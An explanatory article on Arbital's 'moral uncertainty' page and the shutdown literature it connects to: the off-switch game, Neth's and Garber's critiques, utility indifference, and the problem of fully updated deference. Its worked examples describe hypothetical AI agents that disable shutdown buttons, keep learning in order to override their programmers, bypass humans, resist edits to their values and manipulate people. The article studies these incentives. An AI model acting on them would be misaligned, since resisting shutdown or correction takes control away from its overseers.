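# Arbital on moral uncertainty: AI agents unsure which values are correct

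## What the Arbital page says about an agent with uncertain values

In AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, "moral uncertainty" is an agent's uncertainty about which of several utility functions is the correct one to pursue. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can on average. The agent is an idealised decision-maker and need not resemble any existing AI system. Researchers became interested in such agents largely because they hoped a machine unsure of its values might have a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

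The definition comes from *Moral uncertainty*, a short page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others. It was published on Arbital, a website whose founders hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. The Arbital team reported in *What's up with Arbital?* that its attempts to improve intuitive explanations and online debate had failed. The project ended in 2017. By then Yudkowsky had written roughly a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on alignment, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong forum's notice that it had taken over the public pages in February 2025. The page on moral uncertainty no longer shows its original date, but Yudkowsky last edited a companion page, *Ideal target*, on 8 February 2017 and the parent page, *Preference framework*, five days later, so around early 2017 is a fair guess. The page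 is now on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and a mirror site, GreaterWrong.

### Cake, pie and the Kennedy assassination

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, orthodox decision theory holds that an agent facing uncertainty should maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. It then updates on each observation by moving probability towards the hypotheses that made the observation likely and away from the rest.

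In the textbook case, the agent is uncertain only about facts, and its utility function is fixed. Yudkowsky lets the utility function vary from one possible world to another. In the page's example, cake is worth €8 to the agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he did not, where the euro sign marks units of utility, not money. The rule that assigns these values is a meta-utility function, written ΔU, which specifies which utility function is correct in which possible world, with a probability for each. Arbital's more general term for such a rule is a preference framework, a fixed algorithm that determines what the agent prefers. The agent can therefore change its estimate of cake's value as it reads history, while the rule linking that value to history stays the same.

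To see how the agent acts under uncertainty, suppose it is 90% confident that Oswald did it and is also offered a pie worth €9 in every world.

| | Oswald did it (90%) | He did not (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 8 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Pie | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| The better dish, once the truth is known | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |

With no further evidence, the agent takes the pie. If it could learn the truth first, it would eat pie nine times out of ten and cake the tenth time, for an average of 9.1. Checking the archives is therefore worth €0.10 to the agent, and it will pay any amount less than that to do so.

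Yudkowsky writes that the agent "will be motivated to inquire into political history". That holds only if the answer could change a choice. With the pie at €7, the agent would choose cake whoever fired the shots, and with the pie at €11 it would always choose pie, so in neither case does it have a use for the archives. Evidence can also be too weak to matter. Suppose a document is three times as likely to exist if Oswald was innocent. Reading it would lower the agent's confidence in Oswald's guilt from 90% to 75% and raise the expected utility of cake to 8.5, which is still less than the pie's. Cake becomes the better choice only when that confidence drops below one half. An agent that expected to find nothing stronger than this document would have no reason to read it, however unsure it was.

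### Doubt that no evidence can reach

Some doubts never affect a choice because no observation bears on them. The Arbital page illustrates this with a fair quantum coin, flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed by explosives. One utility function, U1, is correct if the coin came up heads, and another, U2, if it came up tails. An agent that sees no way of ever finding out permanently gives each function half the weight. It then acts as if it were certain of a single utility function, 0.5·U1 + 0.5·U2. If the coin decides whether cake is worth 8 or 10, the agent always values cake at 9, and it behaves just like an agent programmed with that value. Yudkowsky concludes that moral uncertainty works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

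Michael Cohen, in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a forum post from 2019, drew a more general lesson. It is natural to think that an agent unsure of its utility function will act conservatively until it knows better. Cohen argued that this intuition tracks the wrong quantity. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many possibilities, and an agent can have any amount of it and still act on a fixed mixture. The quantity that should matter is how much the agent expects to learn. If w(u) is the probability that utility function u is the correct one, the information gained between now and some later time is

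Σ w_later(u) · log( w_later(u) / w_now(u) ),

summed over all the candidate functions. The expected information gain is the average of this over everything the agent might observe in the meantime.

The agent about to read a conclusive archive on the assassination has an expected gain of 0.9·log(1/0.9) + 0.1·log(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits, with logarithms to base 2. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) The agent with the sealed coin is more uncertain, with an entropy of one bit, but its expected gain is zero. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on the post that uncertainty about utility makes a difference only while there is information left to gain. Even then, it may not make a difference. The expected gain from the archive is 0.47 bits whether the pie is worth 7 or 9, but the agent would pay to read it only if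 the pie is worth 9.

Cohen also noted that the expected gain tends towards zero along the course of action the agent follows. The reason is clearest in Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, which describes an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about its surroundings. If the agent's prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain from any exploratory plan therefore goes to zero with probability 1, provided the prior gave the true environment some probability. The proof concerns uncertainty about environments, but the same reasoning applies to utility functions. An agent undecided between four equally likely utility functions has only two bits to learn in total, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a tenth of a bit every day.

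How quickly this happens is less clear. Cohen had written "pretty fast", and Shah objected that the theorem cited in the post describes only the limit. Cohen conceded this, but believed that the expected gains add up to a finite total, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken. A finite total means that the gains approach zero, but it guarantees that rate only if they never increase from one step to the next.

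An agent that has stopped learning may not have learned the right thing. Cohen concluded that designers would have to ensure the agent had "a pretty good grasp on the true utility function" before the information ran out. Shah thought a looser standard would be enough in practice, since a household robot that never works out the best cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

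### Correct according to whom

Yudkowsky calls the end point of all this learning the ideal target of ΔU, or T. If chocolate is worth €8 in worlds where the sky is blue and €5 where it is not, then it is worth €8 in the ideal target, because the sky is blue. Yudkowsky defines T in two ways, as the value of the utility function in the actual world or as its expected value after the agent has updated on all accessible evidence. The definitions agree for chocolate but differ for the sealed coin, where the first gives U1 or U2, depending on how the coin fell, and the second gives the half-and-half mixture. Only the second can guide an agent that will never see the coin, so it is the one to use in predicting behaviour. Yudkowsky's main objection to relying on such agents, the problem of fully updated deference, also starts from the second definition.

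Under both definitions, T is correct only relative to ΔU. The Kennedy assassination has no bearing on the merits of cake, but it matters to the agent because someone wrote a ΔU in which it matters. Yudkowsky accordingly puts "correct" in quotation marks and adds that it is relative to the meta-utility function. Stuart Armstrong had already made this point in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), where he described a moral fact as just one "that the agent has been programmed to consider relevant to its morality". The programmers may make a mistake in ΔU that leaves T different from V, the values they intended, and further evidence then still leads the agent to T.

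Philosophers mean something else by moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do but is still unsure what she ought to do, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. An Arbital agent's doubts about value are doubts about facts, which ΔU has connected to value in advance. In Alice's position, it would have no doubts left, except where ΔU itself left the matter to chance.

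ΔU also fixes in advance how the stakes on one moral theory compare with the stakes on another. Anyone who divides their confidence between rival theories has to make this comparison, and the question takes up much of the philosophers' book. MacAskill and colleagues say that such comparisons are sometimes impossible, and they count this among the most serious problems for their approach. The cake and pie example can show the difficulty. If every value in the not-Oswald worlds is multiplied by ten, cake is worth 100 there and pie 90. Cake still beats pie by the same proportion in those worlds, but the overall totals are now 17.2 for cake and 17.1 for pie, so the agent switches to cake. Whoever writes ΔU chooses that scale, knowingly or not, and the agent has no reason to question the choice.

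### Earlier work on agents that learn their values

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which predates the Arbital page, was an early proposal for a machine that learns its values. Armstrong showed how such an agent can acquire a motive to bias what it learns. In Armstrong's example, the agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which value is right.

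Suppose the agent judges its future acts by its present, divided values. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, which it rates at 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, rated at 0.5, or causing three deaths, rated at 1.5. The average is 1, so it does not ask. The Arbital definition avoids this by scoring each possible world by the utility function that is correct in that world. Asking is then worth 2, and the agent asks.

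A subtler version of the problem remains after this fix. The agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its values stay evenly split until it asks. Asking now brings one cake, worth 1, while not asking brings 1.5. The agent's own action therefore helps determine which values are correct. Armstrong rules this out with a condition called "conservation of expected ethics", which says that no action may change the probability the agent expects, on average, to assign to any utility function being correct. Armstrong found that a stronger form was necessary, in which the same condition holds given any other fact. Tying correctness to who shot Kennedy is safe in this respect, since nothing the agent does now can change that fact. A ΔU that ties correctness to what people will say tomorrow may well fail the test, because the agent can influence what they say.

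An agent that passes this test has no motive to avoid learning, but it is not necessarily corrigible. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

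Soares and colleagues considered whether uncertainty about the utility function could make an agent corrigible, and thought the approach unpromising. They imagine an agent built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to rein it in by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist any attempt to stop it drugging people by turning it off. Its ΔU leaves the choice of drug open, but the programmers object to ΔU itself, about which the agent has no doubts. The following year, other researchers found grounds for more optimism in the off-switch game, a simple model of a robot with an off switch.

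## Why uncertainty seemed to make an agent accept shutdown, 2016 to 2017

An agent with a fixed utility function usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do little for its goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. An agent needs only a goal and some foresight to have this motive, not a survival instinct. Soares and colleagues had tried to remove the motive by adjusting the utility function, but at best they could make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

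Russell hoped a machine could have a reason to accept being switched off, rather than just being indifferent to it. He proposed a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values, but which starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them from people's choices. The machine knows that its owner is a better judge of those values than it is. If the owner reaches for the switch, the machine can infer that it was probably about to do something the owner would regret, so it "actually benefits from being switched off". Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the same hope. People want to shut an AI down when they think it has the wrong values and that they would do better without it. An AI that could think the same about itself would want to shut down too.

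### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this reasoning into a model simple enough to solve. A robot is considering an action that has utility u for a person. The person knows u, which may be positive or negative. The robot has only a probability distribution over u, but it wants the outcome that is best for the person. It moves first and has three options:

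- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields u, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Let G be the average of u, counting negative values as zero, and let L be the average loss, counting positive values as zero. Acting at once is worth G − L, because the robot takes the bad cases along with the good. Waiting is worth G, because the person removes the bad cases. Switching off is worth zero. Waiting is therefore better than acting by L and better than switching off by G, and the robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the two. This gives the paper's first theorem, that with a rational person the incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever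 the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

The hotel example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, retold in Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), illustrates this with numbers. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It thinks the booking's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, the owner has a 60% chance of approving, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise the owner refuses, and the utility is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 is L, which comes from a 40% chance of avoiding an average loss of 20.

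Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. The owner's answer serves the same purpose as the archives did for the agent choosing between cake and pie. The robot learns from it whether u is positive before committing itself.

The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about u. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whatever the value of u, waiting would only give the robot a fixed chance of acting. The expected value of waiting would then lie between those of acting and switching off, so waiting could never be better than both.

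The incentive also weakens as the robot becomes surer of what to do. Suppose it thinks the hotel's utility lies between −10 and 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the advantage of asking has dropped from 8 to 0.5. When beliefs are spread evenly from −a to b, and the average is positive, the advantage is a²/(2(a + b)), which falls to zero as the possibility of a bad booking disappears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that for bell-shaped beliefs, too, the incentive falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. A robot that is certain of u gains nothing by asking even a perfectly rational person, and it loses by asking someone who might answer wrongly.

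### A person who sometimes chooses wrongly

Deferring to the wrong person can be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows well enough what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the value of waiting, for any beliefs and any error rate, which can be used to calculate how much error the robot should tolerate. The paper represents a person who errs as one who sometimes rationally pursues the opposite of their own utility function. If the person chooses wrongly with probability ε, regardless of the stakes, waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. In the hotel example that is 18(1 − ε) − 8ε, or 18 − 26ε. This falls to 10, the value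 of booking outright, when ε is 8/26, so the robot should stop deferring once the owner's error rate exceeds about 31%.

In general, when acting is the robot's best alternative to asking, it will ask only if the owner's error rate is below L/(G + L). For the more confident robot, which is 90% sure its owner wants the hotel, L is 0.5 and G is 40.5, so it will ask only if the owner is wrong less than about 1.2% of the time.

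A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead let the probability of approval rise with u, as 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β set to 10 in the original hotel example, the owner answers wrongly about 14% of the time, but mostly when the hotel makes little difference. Asking is then worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 at a constant error rate of 14%.

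For bell-shaped beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to wait as

σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(u) measures how steeply the probability of approval rises with u, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose choices track u, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The robot defers when the first term is larger.

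Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that it is unrealistic to model a person as sometimes seeking the worst outcome. They instead model someone who reasons well within cognitive limits and reveals preferences from which the robot learns. Their robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person, but it stays under the supervision of a boundedly rational person only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about that person's utility. They also note that someone forced to choose between two options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days, which the robot will mistake for irrationality.

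Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers could secure deference by making the robot more doubtful than its evidence warrants. They had a designer program the robot to treat a customer's signals as noisier than they were. The robot became more willing to wait, but it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt reduced its usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

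Neth argues that the theorem also assumes too much about how the robot reasons. Free information is sure to benefit an agent only if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. Some rival decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent would have to approximate it. An agent that knew this would assign some probability to updating incorrectly, and Neth shows elsewhere that such an agent should sometimes decline to learn. These points show that deference is not guaranteed, but they don't show how often it would fail.

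Misleading answers are a more practical worry, because people lie about their preferences, deceive themselves and say things for strategic effect. Neth uses the confident robot to show that when answers can mislead, a robot may listen to its owner without deferring. At an error rate of 2%, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking outright. The robot is willing to hear the answer, but even after a refusal it would expect the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to the owner, so it would book anyway.

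The owner could hardly call this irrational, and Neth grants that a robot with reasonable beliefs may be right to overrule a doubtful answer. But whether its beliefs are reasonable depends on its prior, and the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from getting such details right. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a machine with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and trusts people's answers slightly less than it should, it will go ahead without asking, which few people would want it to do on a margin of 0.3.

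### When person and robot see different things

In the off-switch game the person knows everything the robot knows, and also knows u. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that a robot can have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. In their main example, someone asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

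| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. A person on version 1.0 faces an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5 and refuses. A person on version 2.0 faces an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 5 and approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which can crash the computer. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

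If either party knows everything useful that the other knows, the better-informed one can safely make every decision. Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, as Garber and colleagues showed with a constructed example. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the best policy is for the assistant always to wait, and the average payoff is 1. When the person sees the whole number, the best policy has the assistant run one kind of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. The extra detail lets them avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

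Communication reliably helps only when there is enough of it. An assistant that can report everything it has seen can always defer without losing anything. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

In all these games, the assistant bypasses the person because this raises their shared payoff. That is alarming mainly if the payoff leaves out something the person cares about, which Garber and colleagues think is likely in practice. They leave open whether such cases are common outside examples built to produce them.

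### Arbital's five policies

In the off-switch game, the robot gives up a single action, and shutdown is always worth zero. Arbital considers an AI that would give up everything it might do later and leave the future to people. The AI starts with three candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, each with probability one third. No outcome is close to best for all three. The AI's meta-utility function also links people's behaviour to the correct utility function. If U2 is correct, for instance, people left to themselves pursue values V2, and the result is fairly good by the standard of U2.

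Suppose the AI comes to favour U1 and starts acting on it, and its programmers then move towards the shutdown button. The AI infers that U1 is wrong and divides its confidence equally between U2 and U3. It now has five policies to choose from. To compare them, suppose each utility function gives 1 to its own best outcome and 0 to the best outcome of any other, and that an even compromise between U2 and U3 scores 0.5 on each. Suppose also that people left alone achieve 0.6 on whichever function is correct.

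| Policy | What the AI does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| π1 | Continues to optimise U1 | 0 |
| π2 | Switches to U2 | 0.5 |
| π3 | Switches to U3 | 0.5 |
| π4 | Optimises the average of U2 and U3 | 0.5 |
| π5 | Shuts down and leaves matters to people | 0.6 |

The AI shuts down. In general it prefers π5 to the compromise when

0.5·U2(u_ΔU) + 0.5·U3(u_ΔU) < 0.5·U2(v2) + 0.5·U3(v3),

where u_ΔU is the best outcome the AI can achieve for the average of the two functions, and v2 and v3 are the outcomes people would bring about in the worlds where U2 and U3 are correct. People need not be as capable as the AI, which could score 1 if it knew which function was right. They have the advantage of aiming at the right target while the AI has to hedge. That advantage grows with the number of possibilities. If n equally likely candidates are incompatible in this way, the AI can expect only 1/n,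 so with ten candidates people need to score just above 0.1.

The condition fails when the AI can hedge with little loss and people achieve little. Arbital's example is an AI that has narrowed the possibilities to paperclips and staples. It can fill half the universe with each and score 0.5 whichever is correct. Even people who wanted paperclips very much would fill only a tiny part of the universe with them. If they filled a thousandth, the AI would need more than a thousand such possibilities before it preferred to shut down.

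Diminishing returns also favour the AI. If utility grows with the square root of the share of resources, splitting them equally between two candidate functions scores about 0.71 on each, more than the 0.6 that people achieve. With three candidates the AI's score drops to 0.58, so shutdown is again the better option.

Arbital suggests that the condition is more likely to hold if the meta-utility function covers a very wide range of candidates, as a realistic one probably would, because hedging across them would then lose a lot of utility. Designers could also make it more likely by using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a utility function from someone's behaviour. The AI would then expect people's actions to reflect the correct function.

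Under each of the five policies, the AI decides using the evidence it already has. Arbital's objection depends on a sixth policy, under which the AI avoids shutdown and keeps learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in their model, where the person's decision is the only source of information about u. They wrote that if there were other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

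## The problem of fully updated deference, 2017

Arbital's policy π6 is for the AI to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as it can about which utility function is correct, and then optimise that function. In the earlier example, the AI had ruled out U1 and considered U2 and U3 equally likely. A compromise was worth 0.5 and shutdown was worth 0.6. If the AI first finds out which function is correct, it can score 1 on that function, minus any utility lost while finding out, so shutdown is no longer its best policy.

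The problem of fully updated deference, as Arbital describes it, arises once the AI has learned the right target. People then lose their one advantage over the AI, which was knowing more about that target, and the AI is the more capable optimiser.

If the AI picks the correct function with probability p and scores nothing otherwise, π6 is worth p, so the AI prefers it to shutdown whenever p is above 0.6. An AI that was sure to learn the answer would still choose π6 if the inquiry used up a third of what it could have achieved. Widening the range of candidates helps little. With ten equally likely candidates, a compromise is worth only 0.1, but an AI that expects to identify the right one still expects to score nearly 1.

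### Resistance before the AI has learned anything

The AI has a reason to disable the shutdown button from the start, while it is still ignorant and before its programmers have had time to correct it. It compares whole plans, and it can carry out π6 only if it is still running when the evidence comes in. With three candidates and no reason to favor any of them, a compromise is worth 1/3, shutdown 0.6 and π6 nearly 1. The AI would therefore accept a loss of up to almost 0.4 to disable the button.

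The programmers might tell the AI that they know something about T, the ideal target at which its learning would end, and that they could serve T better without it. Even if the AI accepts that they know more than it does now, it will still calculate that the best plan is to learn what they know and then act on it with its own greater abilities. Arbital's page on corrigibility rules out this plan. A corrigible agent should let its programmers correct it, rather than take them apart to extract what they know, or work out how they would ideally correct it and then make the correction itself.

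The off-switch game gives a different result because the robot has no better option than to obey once the human refuses its action. Arbital's AI still has a better option than shutting down when it learns that it was wrong about U1. Neth points out that an agent gives up its choice by obeying but keeps all its earlier options if it only listens, so Arbital's AI gains by listening without obeying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded this point for robots with other sources of information. Their game lasts a single round, and they left decisions made over time to later work.

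### Attempts to make the answer unlearnable

One way to block π6 would be to write a ΔU under which the AI believes no observation could reveal whether U2 or U3 is correct. But the AI was willing to defer only because it believed that people's behaviour tracks the correct function, and in that case it can learn which one is correct by watching them.

A numerical example shows why this is hard to escape. Suppose the AI thinks people aim at the correct function with probability q, and that they score 0.6 if they do and 0 if they don't. Shutdown is then worth 0.6q, which beats the compromise only if q is above 5/6. An AI that can see what people are aiming at can aim at the same thing and score 1 whenever they are right, which is worth q. Since q is more than 0.6q, any link between people's aims and the correct function that gives the AI a reason to defer gives it a better reason to observe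 those aims and pursue them itself. This assumes that the AI can read people's aims from their behaviour and pursue them more effectively than people can. An AI that could not read them might still defer.

Designers could instead have the AI believe that people would behave the same way whichever function was correct, so that watching them wouldn't show which one was. For shutdown to remain attractive, that behaviour would have to score more than 0.5 on average across U2 and U3. But the AI could do the same thing itself and, according to Arbital, probably do it better, so its own compromise would have been worth more than 0.5 to begin with. For example, if people would make both paperclips and staples in either case, the AI can make more of both.

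The last option is to tie the AI's doubt to something nobody can observe, like the quantum coin destroyed in its box. People would then aim at the correct function only by luck. With two candidates, q is one half, so shutdown is worth 0.3 and the AI prefers its compromise. It optimises a fixed mixture of the candidates and has the usual reasons to protect itself from shutdown.

### As corrigible as an agent given T outright

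Arbital concludes from this that, in general, a sufficiently intelligent AI whose ΔU updates to T will be just as corrigible or incorrigible as an AI that had T as its utility function from the start. The argument assumes that a capable AI can predict that it will want to run things without human interference after seeing all the evidence. It also assumes that a Bayesian agent, one that updates its probabilities on evidence in the standard way, acts at once on any update it can predict.

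The second premise needs care, because a Bayesian agent cannot predict which way the evidence will move it. If it expected to become surer of U2, it would be surer already. The AI therefore cannot act on T before it knows what T is. But it can predict that it will want to be free to optimise whichever of U2 and U3 the evidence favours. Either way it needs to be running, so it has a reason to protect itself now. In other respects it may behave quite differently from an agent given T. For example, it may ask questions or put off irreversible steps that the other agent would take immediately.

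How close the two agents come on shutdown depends on how well the uncertain one expects to learn:

| Agent | Value of staying on | Value of shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has T from the start | 1 | 0.6 | Resists |
| Expects to identify T with probability 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 | Resists |
| Expects to identify T with probability 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.6 | Shuts down |

Arbital argues that an AI could foresee where its updating will lead by reasoning at a high human level, or perhaps a lower one. This is plausible, since it takes little insight to see that studying a question tends to answer it. The AI also has to learn well enough to exceed the 0.6 threshold, which is a separate ability. But a poor learner may also resist if it expects to improve, because it will take its future ability into account.

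The Bayesian premise is an idealisation, since a real agent may doubt its own updating, a point Neth made against the off-switch theorem. In the example, a small doubt of this kind would not change the AI's choice, because it would prefer shutdown only if it put its chance of settling on the wrong function above 40%. An AI that judged plans by their worst outcome would shut down, because π6 could yield zero while shutdown guarantees 0.6.

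Learning may also have side effects. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that more information can lower expected utility when an agent's actions alter the probabilities of the states it faces. π6 could easily have this effect, since people who see an AI guarding its switch may hide what they want or fight back. If the AI thought that resistance had an even chance of leading to an outcome worth nothing, π6 would be worth at most 0.5 and the AI would shut down. But an agent given T outright would make the same calculation, so this kind of deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about values.

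Whether this is bad for people depends on how far T is from V, the values the programmers intended. Arbital lists several cases in which a difference may do no harm. T and V may disagree only about outcomes short of the best one, or the AI may care only about a limited task and leave everything else alone. T's best outcome may be good enough by V that people do not object, or the gap may be too small to be worth a fight. But according to Arbital, T was likely to be very far from V for any ΔU that anyone knew how to write down in 2017. The alarm about the equivalence depends on this judgement about the proposals of the time, but the argument for the equivalence does not.

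### Changing the meta-utility function

If programmers discover that T is wrong, they would naturally rewrite ΔU, but the AI will judge the rewrite by its current ΔU. It expects to score nearly 1 on whatever T turns out to be if it is left alone, but it might score close to 0 by T if the edit makes it pursue some other function. It therefore resists a change to ΔU for the same reason that an agent with a fixed utility function resists a change to that function.

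Arbital's page on corrigibility extends the earlier example of the agent that drugs people. The agent starts giving people opiates, they resist, and it updates and gives them stimulants instead. Its ΔU contains no hypothesis under which drugging people is wrong, so it can interpret their resistance only as evidence that stimulants are the right drug.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same failure in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that learns its preferences may work out where its learning rule will lead and then ignore the "frantically waving humans" who say they made a mistake in the rule. They add that such an AI may also remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, or manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy.

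A ΔU that reliably led to V would make all this harmless. It might also be much simpler to write than V itself, because it would only have to specify how to find V from the evidence. With such a ΔU, according to Arbital, the programmers could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. They would not need a separate rule to make it careful while it was learning. If they told the young AI that the universe is fragile and that it would do much better by waiting another month, it would wait.

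Such an AI would be aligned, but not necessarily corrigible. If its programmers panicked and mistakenly tried to switch it off, it could have good reason to stop them, and doing so would be right according to V. The programmers need corrigibility because they cannot be sure they have written that ΔU. The nearest thing to a candidate was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's informal proposal that an AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Arbital's view was that no one could write it down as a simple function of what the AI observes.

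### Utility indifference and historical-fact shutdown

According to Arbital, the problem was first noticed in an analysis of "historical-fact shutdown" as a possible alternative to utility indifference. Utility indifference is an attempt to give an agent two utility functions, one for normal work and one for shutting down, balanced so that the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a switch from the first to the second. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, but an indifferent one would have no motive to.

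Armstrong's method adds a bonus to the shutdown function, equal to the difference between the best the AI could expect from normal work and the best it could expect after someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose those are worth 10 and 2. The bonus is 8, and the AI expects 10 either way. Arbital's *Utility indifference* reports a flaw that Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found. If the AI deletes its shutdown code, so that pressing the button would lead to a disaster worth −100, the bonus rises to 110 and the total is still 10, so the AI loses nothing by deleting the code. If the bonus cannot adjust, the AI disapproves of the bonus its future self will use, and its plans become inconsistent over time.

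Another version has the AI act as if the chance of a press were fixed, say at 25%, so that it has no reason to try to change that chance. This leads to strange behaviour. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, the AI can resolve to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. Because it treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%, it wrongly concludes that it has cut the chance of an impact to 25% as well.

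Arbital does not define historical-fact shutdown. The name suggests an agent whose correct utility function depends on some past event, as the value of cake depended on who shot Kennedy, and which treats a press of the button as evidence about that event. Such an agent could not change which function was correct by tampering with the button. But it could investigate the event for itself, and after that it would learn nothing new from a press.

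A commenter on Arbital's page objected that utility indifference treats only the symptoms. The commenter thought corrigibility was worth studying because it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knew how to model. Moral uncertainty at least represents the possibility that an agent's utility function is wrong, so Arbital considers it a necessary step, though not a sufficient one.

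### Death in Damascus

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the kind of agent that is missing, one that reasons as if it were incomplete and its makers might have made design errors. Programmers who try to switch the AI off believe that ΔU will lead it to the wrong answer, even after it has taken their alarm into account. The AI would have to believe this about itself to share their reasoning.

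An ordinary ΔU cannot express that belief. When the AI sees people moving towards the button, it updates, and then thinks it is a good idea to act on its updated beliefs. Telling it that its conclusion is wrong does not help, because an AI that had settled on U2, with U3 as the only alternative, would switch to U3. The doubt has to apply to whatever the AI eventually concludes, including anything it concludes after considering the doubt.

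Arbital found a similar structure in a dilemma that philosophers have discussed since 1978. In the story, as told in *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and dies there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. In the decision problem, you must choose between the two cities, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever one you choose will be fatal. Leaning toward either city therefore gives you a reason to choose the other.

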